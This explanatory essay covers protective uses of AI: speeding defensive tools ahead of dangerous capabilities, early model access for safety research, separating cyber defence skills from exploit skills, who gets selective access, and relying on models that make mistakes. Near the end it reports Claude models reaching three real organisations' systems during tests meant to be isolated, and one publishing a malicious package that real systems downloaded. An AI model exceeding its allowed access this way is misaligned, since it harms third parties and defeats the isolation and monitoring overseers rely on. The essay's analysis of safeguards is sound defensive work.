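The argument is that a small change in timing could matter a lot if it lets a protective tool arrive before the danger it protects against. As a made-up example, suppose models will be able to help someone make a dangerous virus in 18 months, and a good screening system would normally take 20 months to build. Building it three months sooner would have it ready a month before the danger, even though this would hardly affect AI progress overall. People can also build a tool without anyone else's agreement, whereas slowing dangerous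 capabilities may require rival companies or countries to cooperate.

Developers can speed up such tools by collecting the right training data, building scaffolds and interfaces in advance, and reserving computing power for them.

One reader thought the proposal overestimated how much of this work needs special effort. Politicians and businesses already want better forecasts and negotiation tools, so companies will probably build those anyway. The reader would focus the effort on safety research, which has less commercial value and where safety researchers have useful data, such as drafts and project notes. The reply was that the market may still be too slow, and that the most profitable forecasting tools may not be the ones that matter most for safety. Both points seem right, and a sensible priority would be tools that protect the public but few customers would pay for, such as early detection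 of new viruses.

Some people also want safety researchers to get new models first. The forecaster who predicted that capabilities research would speed up before safety research did suggested that a company could use each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. The forecaster also wanted companies to promise a share of their computing power to automated safety research.

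If researchers spent three weeks of a one-month head start adapting their tools, they would have about one week of useful work before the capabilities teams got the model. With a pipeline ready, they could use nearly the whole month. In the automated alignment researchers study by Chen and colleagues, agents needed at most two days for each of the main runs, which suggests that researchers could complete several such runs in that time. The delay would reduce the company's lead over competitors, though, so a company is more likely to keep a promise to wait if its rivals make the same one.

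### The same skill can serve attack and defence

If defenders and attackers need the same skills, a developer may not be able to help one without helping the other. This is a serious problem in cybersecurity, where both begin by finding a flaw. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to develop exploits because defenders use them to prove that a flaw is real.

But the skills aren't identical. A defender also has to explain the flaw, write a patch that doesn't break anything and get it accepted, while an attacker has to get past other defences and avoid detection. OpenAI's results suggest that developers can separate these skills to some extent. Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on the test that rewarded good reports, yet it refused nearly all advanced exploit requests. Many defenders can therefore do useful work with Sol, the less permissive model.

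The overlap is smaller for some other kinds of protection. Screening DNA orders and watching for outbreaks don't require a model that can design a pathogen, although the people who build tools for this work need to know what to look for. CSIS recommends faster vaccine development and AI-assisted disease surveillance alongside limits on access. A developer could remove a tool's riskiest skills, test whether it is still useful for protection, and release it more widely if it is.

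### Who gets to choose the defenders?

Selective access gives the developer a lot of power. Anthropic's launch partners included some of the world's largest companies, which could secure their products before smaller competitors knew about the flaws. Countries outside the programme have to rely on others to fix the software they use. Anthropic also presented the project partly as a reason for the US and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI, so people elsewhere may not see it as neutral.

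Both companies have made changes that reduce this problem. Glasswing's rules originally kept findings within the programme, but in May Anthropic began letting partners share them with regulators, industry bodies and the public, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, and its *Daybreak* web page invites local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers to apply. The subsidy pays for use of OpenAI's own products, so it also brings the company customers. Some recipients may not be able to afford the tools when the subsidy ends.

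The companies still decide who counts as a trusted defender. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large projects of this kind. CSIS points to GOLD EAGLE, a new US clearinghouse that coordinates AI-assisted work to find and fix flaws, and wants something comparable for biology and nuclear security. An outside body could publish its criteria and hear appeals from people refused access, but the model or details of unfixed flaws could also leak from it.

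Some protective tools could concentrate power even if everyone had access to the underlying model. The proposal for existential security tools acknowledges that better coordination could help a small group take control, and that tools for making binding commitments could help people make credible threats. These tools need the same two measurements as a model that finds software flaws.

### Depending on models that make mistakes

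Early use can also make people depend on a model before they know how reliable it is. Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 changes from Patch the Planet that projects had accepted. It found 21 regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did. Sixteen affected how the software functioned, one affected its speed, and four caused problems with building or testing it. None broke a security protection. This was an internal review of work in which human engineers took part, and it didn't compare the changes with patches written by people alone, so it doesn't show whether AI made regressions more common.

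A rate of about one regression for every six changes may be acceptable when the alternative is leaving a serious security flaw unfixed. But pressure to install fixes quickly can leave less time to catch regressions. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written security patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them. This is reasonable for a customer who can test the patch and undo it, but it is a poor option for a hospital that can't.

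A model can also do damage by exceeding its instructions. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unintended access to three real organisations' systems during security tests that were supposed to be isolated. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, reports that one model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. A defender who gives an agent access to a live network faces a similar risk, so OpenAI advises Daybreak users to isolate agents, monitor what they do and specify which systems they may access.

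A developer can deploy a model before it is perfectly reliable by starting with work that people can check and undo. For example, the model might search a copy of the code and suggest patches long before anyone lets it change a live system. Waiting for perfect reliability would leave known flaws open while attackers get better tools. Defenders should also occasionally practise working without the model, because its developer may have to withdraw it after an incident, possibly when attacks are at their worst.
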